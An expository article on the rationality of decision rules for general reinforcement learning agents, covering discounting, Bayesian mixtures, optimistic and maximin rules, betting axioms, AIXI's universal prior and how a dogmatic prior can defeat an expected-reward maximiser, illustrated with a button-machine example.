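# Rationality of decision rules for general reinforcement learning agents

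## Agents, environments and decision rules

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. It tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment whose workings it does not know at first. Most researchers assume that the agent sees everything relevant and can return to any situation it has left. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far, much of it hidden from the agent, and one mistake may permanently prevent the agent from collecting much reward.

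An agent with several hypotheses about its environment still has to choose one action, and a decision rule is a procedure for making that choice from the hypotheses. The agent might average over the hypotheses, with weights fixed in advance, and maximise expected reward. It might instead act on the hypothesis most favourable to it, guard against the least favourable one, or temporarily set reward aside to explore. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) developed a framework for comparing such rules, and acknowledged that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in a fully general setting. The choice of rule therefore needs some other justification, and what could count as one is disputed.

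### Histories, policies and value

A machine has two buttons and no display. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 at every press. Button B gives no reward for the first two consecutive presses and a reward of 1 for each consecutive press after that. Pressing A resets the count.

The agent's *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, such as "A, 0.5; B, 0; B, 0; B, 1". An *environment* is a function that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the whole history and the latest action. The machine is an environment in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1. A *policy* is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Examples are "always press B" and "press B until it pays, then press A".

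To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for a whole stream of future rewards. The usual device is geometric discounting: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after the history $h_{<t}$ that precedes step $t$, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big], \qquad V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

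The second quantity is the best value still attainable from that history. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pressing A forever has value $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ at the start, and pressing B forever has value $0.9^2/(1-0.9) = 8.1$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the order reverses, and A has value 1 and B has value 0.5, because the first two presses of B, which earn no reward, now have more weight than all later presses combined. Some papers, such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$ so that values lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't change how policies compare.

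An agent's *effective horizon* is how far ahead it looks in practice. A common rule of thumb is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which gives 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$. Kim and Lee define it more precisely as the smallest number of steps $H$ after which at most a fraction $\eta$ of the total discount weight remains, so that $\gamma^{H} \le \eta$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this gives 44 steps. Other discount schemes let the horizon lengthen as the agent ages. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) wanted to allow for this in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, partly because people tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older, and partly because the growth of the horizon determines whether certain guarantees are possible.

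The horizon matters for the choice of rule because real agents often cannot plan as far ahead as they should. By the rule of thumb, a discount factor of 0.99999 gives a horizon of 100,000 steps, and Sunehag and Hutter point out that simulating that many steps before each move is infeasible. A program that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man may therefore plan only to the end of the current one. This would do no harm if the program knew the game perfectly, but a program that is still learning may settle into a poor way of playing, because its planning ignores how what it learns now could help in later games.

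### Why the general case is harder

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the latest observation, called the state, and the current action determine the probabilities of what comes next. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) defines the problem so that what comes next can depend on the entire history, then notes that most methods add structure of this kind.

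Even the two-button machine does not fit the MDP model. The agent has just seen a reward of 0 both after one press of B and after two in a row, but the next press of B gives a reward of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A display with a run counter would make the machine an MDP. Without the display, it is a *partially observable* MDP, whose state the agent has to infer. Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that any environment is a partially observable MDP if the entire history is taken as the state.

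The drawback of that trick is that no history ever repeats. A learner in a small MDP can return to a state many times and rely on averages of what follows each action. In the general case there is nothing to average over, as Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) explain in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent instead discards whole environments when the rewards it collects differ too much from the rewards expected in those environments. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise tries to place constraints only on the interface between agent and environment, but concedes that learning might seem to need some repeatability in the world. In the framework used here, that structure comes from the agent's set of hypotheses.

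Errors may also be permanent. Much of the theory for MDPs assumes *ergodicity*, which means that under any policy the agent reaches every state from every other in finite expected time. This assumption suits video games, where losing restarts the game, but not a robot that can drive off a cliff. *Position* (2026), a position paper on deployed systems, argues that environments outside the laboratory are rarely ergodic, stationary or resettable.

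The formalism still makes one simplifying assumption, that the agent is outside its environment and the two affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike considers this accurate for a chess program but often false for real-world agents, which are part of their environment.

### Mixtures and realizability

A variant of the machine has a third button, C, and comes in two models. The agent does not know which model it has. On the *generous* machine, B works as described and C gives a reward of 1 at every press. On the *harsh* machine, B never gives a reward, and the first press of C burns out the circuit, after which no button gives any reward. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 on both models until the circuit burns out.

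One way to handle the uncertainty is to give each hypothesis a prior weight and average them into a single environment, the *mixture*. Write $e_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ observations and rewards, and $a_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ actions. For a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ with prior weights $w(\nu)$, the mixture $\xi$ is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

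where each term is the probability of those observations and rewards given those actions. With equal weights on the two machines, the first press of C pays 1 with probability one half in the mixture, although neither machine contains any randomness. The chance reflects the agent's ignorance. As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards the hypotheses that predicted it well, and the value of a policy in the mixture is always the average of its values in the separate environments under the current weights:

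$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

AIXI, the best-known agent in this literature, maximises value in a mixture over all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "general" here means that the dynamics and rewards can be arbitrary computable functions.

Most results about such agents rely on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Leike regards this assumption as weak when the class is as large as that of all computable environments. It is strong when the class is small. Suppose B gives a reward only from the tenth consecutive press onward. An agent with just the two hypotheses above tries B three times, gets no reward, and assigns all its probability to the harsh machine. It then goes back to A, which gives the predicted reward of 0.5, so it never gets evidence that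 it was wrong.

### The two parts of an agent

Sunehag and Hutter divide an agent into two functions. The *hypothesis-generating function* $G$ takes the history $h$ and returns a finite set of environments. The *decision function* $f$ takes that set and returns an action, so the agent plays $a = f(G(h))$. The history therefore affects the action only through the set of environments.

Different assumptions about the environment call for different versions of $G$. If the true environment is one of finitely many deterministic ones, $G$ can remove each hypothesis that the history contradicts. If the environments are stochastic, an unlikely observation is not enough to rule out a hypothesis, so $G$ might instead remove a hypothesis once the probability it assigned to the history falls below a fixed fraction of the highest probability assigned by any other hypothesis. If the class is infinite,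 $G$ can start with a small set of hypotheses and add new ones over time.

The split allows a clean comparison, since one can hold the set $M = G(h)$ fixed and vary only the rule. Writing $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ for the value from the present moment on, the three rules choose

- expected value: $\arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu\in M} w_{\nu}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$
- optimistic: $\arg\max_{\pi}\max_{\nu\in M} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$
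- maximin: $\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu\in M} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$

and the agent then takes the first action of the chosen policy. Sunehag and Hutter develop the first two at length and note in a remark that reversing the roles of acceptance and rejection in their axioms for optimism yields a pessimistic counterpart. Here is how the rules score three policies for the three-button machine, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and, for the expected value, equal weights.

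| Policy | Value, generous machine | Value, harsh machine | Expected value | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A for ever | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Press B three times; stay with B if it pays, otherwise go back to A | 8.10 | 3.65 | 5.87 | 8.10 | 3.65 |
| Press C for ever | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The expected-value agent presses B, the optimist presses C and the maximin agent presses A. They would make the same choices if all policies were considered, not just the few listed. No policy earns more than 5 on the harsh machine, so no policy has a worst case above 5, and no policy earns more than 10 on any machine. Pressing B lets the expected-value agent tell the machines apart without risking the circuit.

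Only the first rule uses the prior weights. An agent that maximises expected value presses A if it gives the generous machine a weight below about 0.30, and C if the weight is above about 0.66. It can therefore make the same choice as either of the other two agents, depending on weights that someone had to choose before there was any evidence.

The rules also differ in what the agent learns. The maximin agent presses A and receives 0.5, as both hypotheses predicted. Its set of hypotheses doesn't change, so it keeps pressing A, even on a generous machine that would have paid twice as much. The optimist learns which machine it faces from its first press, but on the harsh machine it learns this too late to benefit. All three rules give the same result when the set contains only one hypothesis. One can therefore also describe a Bayesian agent as one whose hypothesis-generating function returns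 only the mixture, so that the decision function only has to maximise value.

### Yardsticks for judging an agent

*Pareto optimality* is the least demanding test. A policy passes if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in one. All three policies in the table pass. "Press B for ever" fails because it earns 8.1 on the generous machine and 0 on the harsh one, while testing B before going back to A earns the same on the generous machine and more on the harsh one. The test becomes weaker as the class grows, and Leike proved that every policy passes once the class contains all computable environments.

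*Asymptotic optimality* asks whether the agent eventually does as well as it still can. Lattimore and Hutter define two versions. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and let the history be the one the agent itself produces. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

and weakly so if the average of this gap over the first $t$ steps goes to zero. The weak version leaves room for serious mistakes without end, provided they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, so the agent may go on exploring at a falling rate. Where chance is involved the strong version requires convergence with probability one. Leike also studies convergence *in mean*, where only the expected gap has to vanish, while Kim and Lee settle for a gap that eventually stays within some small $\varepsilon$.

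None of these definitions limits how many steps an agent can spend performing poorly. *Sample complexity* measures this by counting errors. Lattimore and colleagues call a step an error if the agent's value there is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable value. The sample complexity is the smallest number $\Lambda$ such that, in every environment of the class, the agent makes more than $\Lambda$ errors with probability less than $\delta$.

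*Regret* is a different kind of measure. It takes the total reward that the best policy would have collected over the first $m$ steps and subtracts what the agent collected:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big].$$

The usual aim is *sublinear* regret, meaning that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Regret ignores discounting, so an agent that pursues its own discounted goal perfectly can still have linear regret. On the original two-button machine, for example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ that knows exactly how the machine works presses A, and its regret grows by half a point per step.

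These measures differ mainly in what they compare the agent with. Asymptotic optimality and sample complexity compare it with the best it could still do given its own history, while regret compares it with the best policy followed from the first step. The three-button machine shows how differently the measures can rate the same policy. The error column below uses $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and whichever machine is worse for the policy; the regret columns hold from the third step on.

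| Policy | Number of errors | Regret, generous machine | Regret, harsh machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A for ever | unlimited | $0.5m$ | 0 |
| Test B, then settle | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Press C for ever | 1 | 0 | $0.5m$ |

Always pressing C has the best sample complexity of the three, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal on both machines. On the harsh machine, it destroys the circuit at the first step. After that, the best attainable value is 0, so the agent's value of 0 is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noted when they wrote their definitions that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lists asymptotic optimality among the less obvious ways of assuming that all errors are recoverable, since an agent can cause a catastrophe and still meet the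 criterion by making the best of what remains.

Regret includes no such allowance, and by that measure only the cautious test of B does well on both machines. It does so only because the example happens to include a safe experiment that reveals which machine the agent faces. Without button B, an agent that never presses C loses half a point per step on the generous machine, and one that does press C loses half a point per step on the harsh machine from then on. Choosing between the two at random only divides the expected loss between the machines, so no policy has sublinear regret on both.

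## Maximising expected reward under one prior

One argument for maximising expected reward under one prior starts from a few conditions on how an agent responds to bets that don't refer to probability. Any agent that meets these conditions provably acts as if it had a single probability distribution and maximised expected reward under it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti pioneered this way of deriving probabilities from betting behaviour, and *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) extended it to agents whose actions affect what happens next.

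### Four axioms about bets

A bet is a list of payoffs $x = (x_1,\dots,x_m)$, one for each possible outcome, in units of reward. On the three-button machine the outcomes could be "generous" and "harsh", and the bet $(3,-1)$ then pays 3 if the machine is generous and costs 1 if it is harsh. Let $Z$ be the set of bets that the agent finds acceptable and $\tilde{Z}$ the set that it finds rejectable. A bet belongs to both sets if the agent doesn't mind either way. Sunehag and Hutter call an agent *strictly rational* if it satisfies four axioms:

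1. **Completeness.** Every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. **Symmetry.** A bet $x$ is acceptable exactly when the opposite bet $-x$ is rejectable.
3. **Convexity of accepting.** If $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, so is $\lambda x + \kappa y$ for any positive $\lambda$ and $\kappa$.
4. **Accepting sure profits.** If $x$ pays more than zero in every outcome, it is acceptable and not rejectable.

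These conditions exclude both rivals from the previous section. An optimist accepts any bet that looks good under the hypothesis most favourable to it, so it accepts both $(2,-3)$ and $(-3,2)$. By convexity it must also accept their sum, $(-1,-1)$. Symmetry then makes $(1,1)$ rejectable, although $(1,1)$ is a sure profit. The maximin agent violates symmetry because it rejects both $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A looser set of axioms, which drops half of symmetry, admits the optimist. Whether anyone could exploit an agent that takes its bets one at a time is a separate dispute.

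The representation theorem states that a strictly rational agent has a unique probability vector $p$ such that

$$\Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i > 0\Big\} \subseteq Z \subseteq \Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

The agent accepts every bet with a positive expected payoff and rejects every bet with a negative one. It may accept or reject a bet whose expected payoff is zero.

The proof is geometric. With two outcomes, every bet is a point in the plane. The convexity assumption makes $Z$ a convex cone, and symmetry makes the rejectable set its reflection through the origin, $-Z$. The cone is not the whole space, because $(1,\dots,1)$ is a sure profit and therefore not rejectable, so by symmetry $(-1,\dots,-1)$ is not acceptable.

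Suppose some bet $x$ lay in the interior of both cones. Then $-x$ would also lie in the interior of $Z$, and adding the two would put a small ball around the zero bet inside $Z$. Scaling up the ball would make every bet acceptable, which is impossible. The two interiors therefore do not overlap, and by the Hahn–Banach theorem a hyperplane (in the plane, a line) separates them. It passes through the origin because the zero bet is its own opposite, and so is both acceptable and rejectable. By completeness, every bet lies in at least one of the cones, so $Z$ contains every bet strictly on its side of the hyperplane.

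A half-space of this kind consists of the bets with $\sum_i p_i x_i \ge 0$, where $p$ is a vector perpendicular to the boundary. No $p_i can be negative. If one were, a bet with an enormous payoff in outcome $i$ and tiny positive payoffs elsewhere would fall outside the half-space, even though it makes a profit in every outcome. Rescaling $p$ so that its entries sum to 1 turns it into a probability vector. The slope of the boundary therefore gives the agent's odds. For example, if $(3,-1)$ lies on the boundary, the agent gives the generous machine a probability of one quarter.

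The argument depends on completeness more than it seems to. Sunehag and Hutter regard completeness as part of the setting, since an agent facing a bet has to do something. But in their 2011 paper, they concede that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities at all. Someone choosing between two pizza companies with equally good pizzas at the same price only has to think that one is more often on time. Numerical probabilities become unavoidable when the agent must respond coherently to every possible reward structure. Even then, they are implicit in its choices, so the agent could be a dog or a list of rules.

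### A policy as a single bet

Unlike a bettor at a racecourse, a reinforcement learning agent affects what happens through its actions. Sunehag and Hutter therefore treat a choice between two actions as a choice between two environments, each with its own bet. The axioms then yield one set of probabilities conditional on each action. A series of decisions reduces to a single decision, because the agent can start by choosing a policy that fixes its response to every possible history. Each policy is then one bet whose possible outcomes are complete histories, each with a probability and a total reward.

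The idea is easier to see if we treat the environments as the outcomes, which we can do because no button press changes which machine the agent has. "Press C for ever" is then the bet $(10, 0)$, and "press A for ever" is the bet $(5,5)$. Preferring C to A means accepting the difference between them, $(5,-5)$, which an agent does if it thinks the generous machine is more likely than not. Preferring to test B first rather than press A means accepting $(3.1, -1.355)$. This bet breaks even when the generous machine has a probability of about 0.30, which explains the threshold in the previous section.

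For a whole class of environments, the same reasoning gives

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_{\nu}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\epsilon) = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty history and $\xi$ the mixture. This is AIXI in its general form, and Sunehag and Hutter note that agents of this form, and no others, satisfy the strict axioms.

The betting axioms imply Bayes' rule, so learning needs no further axiom. Suppose an agent has coherent odds on a pair of horse races and the first race is over. It can treat a bet on the second race as a bet on both races that pays nothing if the outcome contradicts the known result. Its odds on the second race are then conditional probabilities given the first result, as Bayes' rule requires.

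If the class of environments is infinite, an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still give every environment a probability of zero. One example is an agent that judges a bet by its long-run average payoff along a list of the environments. Sunehag and Hutter exclude such agents with a *monotonicity* condition, which requires the decision on an infinite bet to match the decisions on all sufficiently long finite parts of it.

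The weights also depend on how one measures success. Maximising expected reward with weights $w_\nu$ gives the same initial choice as maximising the expected fraction of the best attainable reward with weights proportional to $w_\nu V^{*}_\nu$. An observer therefore could not infer the agent's beliefs from that choice alone.

### Axioms for the reward

The betting argument assumes that total discounted reward measures what the agent wants, and derives the probabilities. Two later papers instead take probabilities as given and examine when preferences can be expressed as discounted reward.

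*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) begins with the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, applied to preferences over probability distributions of histories. Completeness and transitivity require a full ranking without cycles. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is equally preferred. Together these axioms guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value represents the preferences.

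That is already enough if rewards may depend on the entire history, because the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility it brings. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom, *temporal $\gamma$-indifference*. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the strength of preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

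$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed before it. Some familiar goals fail the test. Maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit can violate independence, and penalising the variance of the total can violate the new axiom.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a similar equation from seven axioms, but allows the discount factor to exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the weight on far-future rewards still shrinks in the long run. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. The high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, rewards that fit the best course of action give the high path a value of −30 and the middle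 path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the high path. Pitis shows that every fixed factor below 1 has this problem.

He also proves that, for any fixed discount factor, some reward function makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. The reversal therefore harms only suboptimal agents, though in practice all agents may be suboptimal. Bowling and colleagues remark that their own axioms constrain the goal, while Sunehag and Hutter put conditions on an agent whose goal is already fixed. A full defence of maximising expected discounted reward needs both kinds of condition. The goal needs to satisfy weaker conditions in general reinforcement learning than in the standard theory, because rewards may depend on the whole history.

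### AIXI and the universal prior

Nothing in the betting axioms favours one prior over another. An agent that is almost certain of an absurd hypothesis can satisfy them all. AIXI in the narrower sense adds a particular prior over all computable environments. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, sets

$$w_{\nu} \propto 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

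where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment with a 20-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits.

The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on predicting sequences. Feed a universal machine $U$ with coin flips instead of a program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with the string $x$. The answer is

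$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$. If $\lambda_T$ is the corresponding distribution for any other machine $T$, then $\lambda_U(x) \ge c\,\lambda_T(x)$ for every string $x$. The constant $c$ is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $q$ is the piece of code that makes $U$ imitate $T$. This property, *dominance*, means that the universal prior never gives any computable rival less than a fixed share of its due, and the convergence results for Solomonoff's method rest on it.

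It is harder to settle whether the prior is also neutral. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives it partly from a principle of indifference, which it illustrates with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code for the contents first separates fruit from vegetables, indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit one quarter. If the code has one symbol per object, each object gets one third. Indifference therefore determines the probabilities only after someone has chosen a code, which for AIXI means choosing a universal machine. An unlucky choice can make the agent perform very badly.

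*From AGI to ASI* calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though other agents can earn more in some environments. This is true by definition, and it means that AIXI also scores highest on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages reward across environments with the same weights. No computer can run AIXI, because its prior is incomputable. Justifying AIXI as a standard requires results that do more than restate its definition.

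### Doing as well as any policy could

Hutter supplied such results, and most of the proofs use little more than the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments. The Bayesian policy is Pareto optimal because a policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in some would have a higher weighted average, and the Bayesian policy already has the highest. Pareto optimality is a weak distinction in large classes of environments. The same argument shows, more informatively, that if a policy beats the Bayesian one in some environments, its weighted losses in others must be at least as large as its weighted gains. On the three-button machine with equal weights, switching from the test of B to pressing C gains 1.9 on the generous machine and loses about 3.6 on the harsh one.

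His main theorem concerns *self-optimising* policies, whose average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the lifetime $m$ grows. If any such policy exists, the Bayesian policy $\pi_\xi$ is self-optimising too. To see why, let $\tilde{\pi}$ be the successful policy, let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $V$ stand for expected total reward over $m$ steps. Then

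$$w_{\mu}\big(V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\big(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\pi_\xi}_{\nu}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\big(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\tilde{\pi}}_{\nu}\big).$$

The first step adds terms that cannot be negative. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value of all policies. Dividing by $w_\mu$ shows that the Bayesian agent's loss in the true environment is at most $1/w_\mu$ times the average loss of $\tilde{\pi}$.

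In the three-button example, testing B leads to a regret of 2 on one machine and 1.5 on the other, an average of 1.75. A Bayesian agent that gives the two machines equal weight has an average regret of at most 1.75, so it loses at most 3.5 points on either machine, however long it runs. Without button B, the theorem does not apply because no policy succeeds on both machines.

Hutter applies the theorem to MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, a looser version of ergodicity than the one described earlier. In this class, an agent can succeed by acting at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimating the transition probabilities, and then following the policy that is best according to the estimates. The random phase takes up a fraction of about $m^{-1/3}$ of its lifetime, and the estimation errors add a loss of about the same size per step, so the average loss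 shrinks at that rate. By the theorem, the existence of such an agent is enough to show that the Bayesian agent, which has no random phase, also succeeds.

This is perhaps the best argument for the Bayesian rule, because if any method succeeds in the long run across the class, the Bayesian agent does too. That success can take a long time, though. Under the universal prior, an environment with a 100-bit program has a factor $1/w_\mu$ of at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic lifetime. For discounted rewards, Hutter's application to MDPs also requires the effective horizon to grow without limit, which holds for discount weights of $1/k^2$ at step $k$ but not for geometric discounting.

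### Beliefs converge only along the path taken

With a fixed discount factor, one has to ask more directly what a Bayesian agent learns. If the prior gives the true environment a weight $w_\mu > 0$, then $\xi(\cdot) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(\cdot)$, so the mixture never rules out anything that can really happen. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then guarantees that the forecasts of $\xi$ and $\mu$ *merge*. Measure the distance between two forecasts by the largest disagreement about any event $E$:

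$$d(P,Q) = \sup_{E}|P(E)-Q(E)|.$$

This distance goes to zero with probability one as the history grows. The result is strong because the events include statements about the entire infinite future. Sunehag and Hutter add that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the two values of a policy differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value therefore converges to the true value.

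But both forecasts assume that the agent keeps following its policy, and they may differ about anything else. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the problem with a line of six positions. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0 per step. The reward is −1 per step at the four middle positions. At the right end, it is 1 per step under one hypothesis and −1 under the other.

Suppose the right end gives positive reward, and the agent starts with equal weights and a discount factor of 0.9. Walking there and staying is worth about 3.1, while standing still is worth 0. If the right end were bad, the agent would have to walk back, and the whole trip would be worth about −6.1. The expected value of walking right is therefore about −1.5, so the agent stays where it is. It correctly predicts a reward of 0 at every step but never learns anything about the right end.

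To prove that AIXI is asymptotically optimal, Sunehag and Hutter therefore add a condition that they call restrictive. From some time on, the best value in the mixture must be at least as high as the best value in the true environment. Once the forecasts have merged to within a small error $\varepsilon$ in value, the conclusion takes one line:

$$V^{\pi^{*}}_{\mu}(h) \;\ge\; V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; V^{*}_{\mu}(h)-\varepsilon.$$

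The condition fails on the line because the best value in the mixture is 0, while the best value in the true environment is about 3.1. An agent that underestimates the value of something it has not tried may never have a reason to try it.

### Why a lifelong planner needs no exploration rule

A defender of the Bayesian rule can reply that standing still was the right decision. The agent allowed for what it might find, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the information was not worth the walk. With a factor of 0.95 and the same weights, the walk has an expected value of about 2.6, so the agent explores without being told to. The decision changes at a factor just below 0.93.

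This works because an optimal plan includes the agent's future reactions. Hutter writes the best value by alternating between choosing the best action and averaging over the possible observations. Later actions can depend on earlier observations, so the value of an action includes the benefit of better decisions its result makes possible. On the three-button machine with $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal weights, testing B is worth 0.87 more than committing to any one button. Knowing the machine from the outset would be worth 2.5 more on average, so testing B gains about a third of the value of full knowledge.

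*From AGI to ASI* makes the same point about AIXI, whose exploration is implicit. The agent finds an uncertain action attractive only if it expects what it learns to raise its later reward, whereas a novelty bonus also rewards useless discoveries. The agent stops exploring once it is certain enough.

All of this depends on planning far enough ahead. Without discounting, testing B has a higher expected reward than pressing A only if the plan covers more than seven steps, so an agent that looks five steps ahead has no reason to test B, even if it has the right hypotheses and weights. Sunehag and Hutter therefore consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can optimise the plan for its entire life, and want looser ones for an agent that has to decide in stages. They note that Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI with such a short horizon and added random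 moves to make it explore.

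## How a bad prior can defeat the expected-reward maximiser

A Bayesian agent that plans for its whole life explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile. A bad prior can therefore keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct that prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly this can affect AIXI. The priors in the paper give every computable environment a positive weight, so AIXI can fail even when the true environment is among its hypotheses.

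A bad prior does much less harm in pure prediction. On a computable sequence, Solomonoff's method makes at most a fixed multiple of $K$ errors, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and changing the universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. This is because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol regardless of its prediction.

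### A prior under which no action matters

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, which ignores all later rewards. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary universal machine $U$ runs a program $p$ on the agent's actions. Leike and Hutter build a second machine $U'$ that reads $m$ extra bits $s$ before the program:

$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:t}) = U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \mathrm{xor}\ s_{1:t}).$$

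Wherever $s$ has a 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action before $p$ receives it. All strings $s$ have the same weight, so either action reaches $p$ as 0 or as 1 with equal probability. The forecast for the first $m$ steps is therefore the same whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same expected reward, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This construction is fragile because an agent that cares about step $m+1$ regains control at that step, so each lifetime needs its own machine. Leike and Hutter also consider $U'$ unnatural because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits.

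### The dogmatic prior

Their second construction works for unlimited lifetimes. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The *dogmatic prior* combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

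The weights sum to less than 1, which the theory permits. Only their ratio matters, so the agent gives $\nu$ probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ probability $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that departs from $\pi$ expects a value of 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so departing is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is worth $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ under both $\nu$ and $\xi$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ after every history $h$ at which this value exceeds $\varepsilon$.

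The three-button example shows how little prior weight on a *dogmatic* machine is enough to defeat the expected-reward maximiser. On this machine, A gives a reward of 0.5 and the first press of any other button burns out the circuit. We split the remaining weight equally between the generous and harsh machines. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected values are as follows.

| Weight on the dogmatic machine | Press A for ever | Test B, then settle | Press C for ever |
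|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.87 | 5.00 |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.50 |
| 0.20 | 5.00 | 4.70 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

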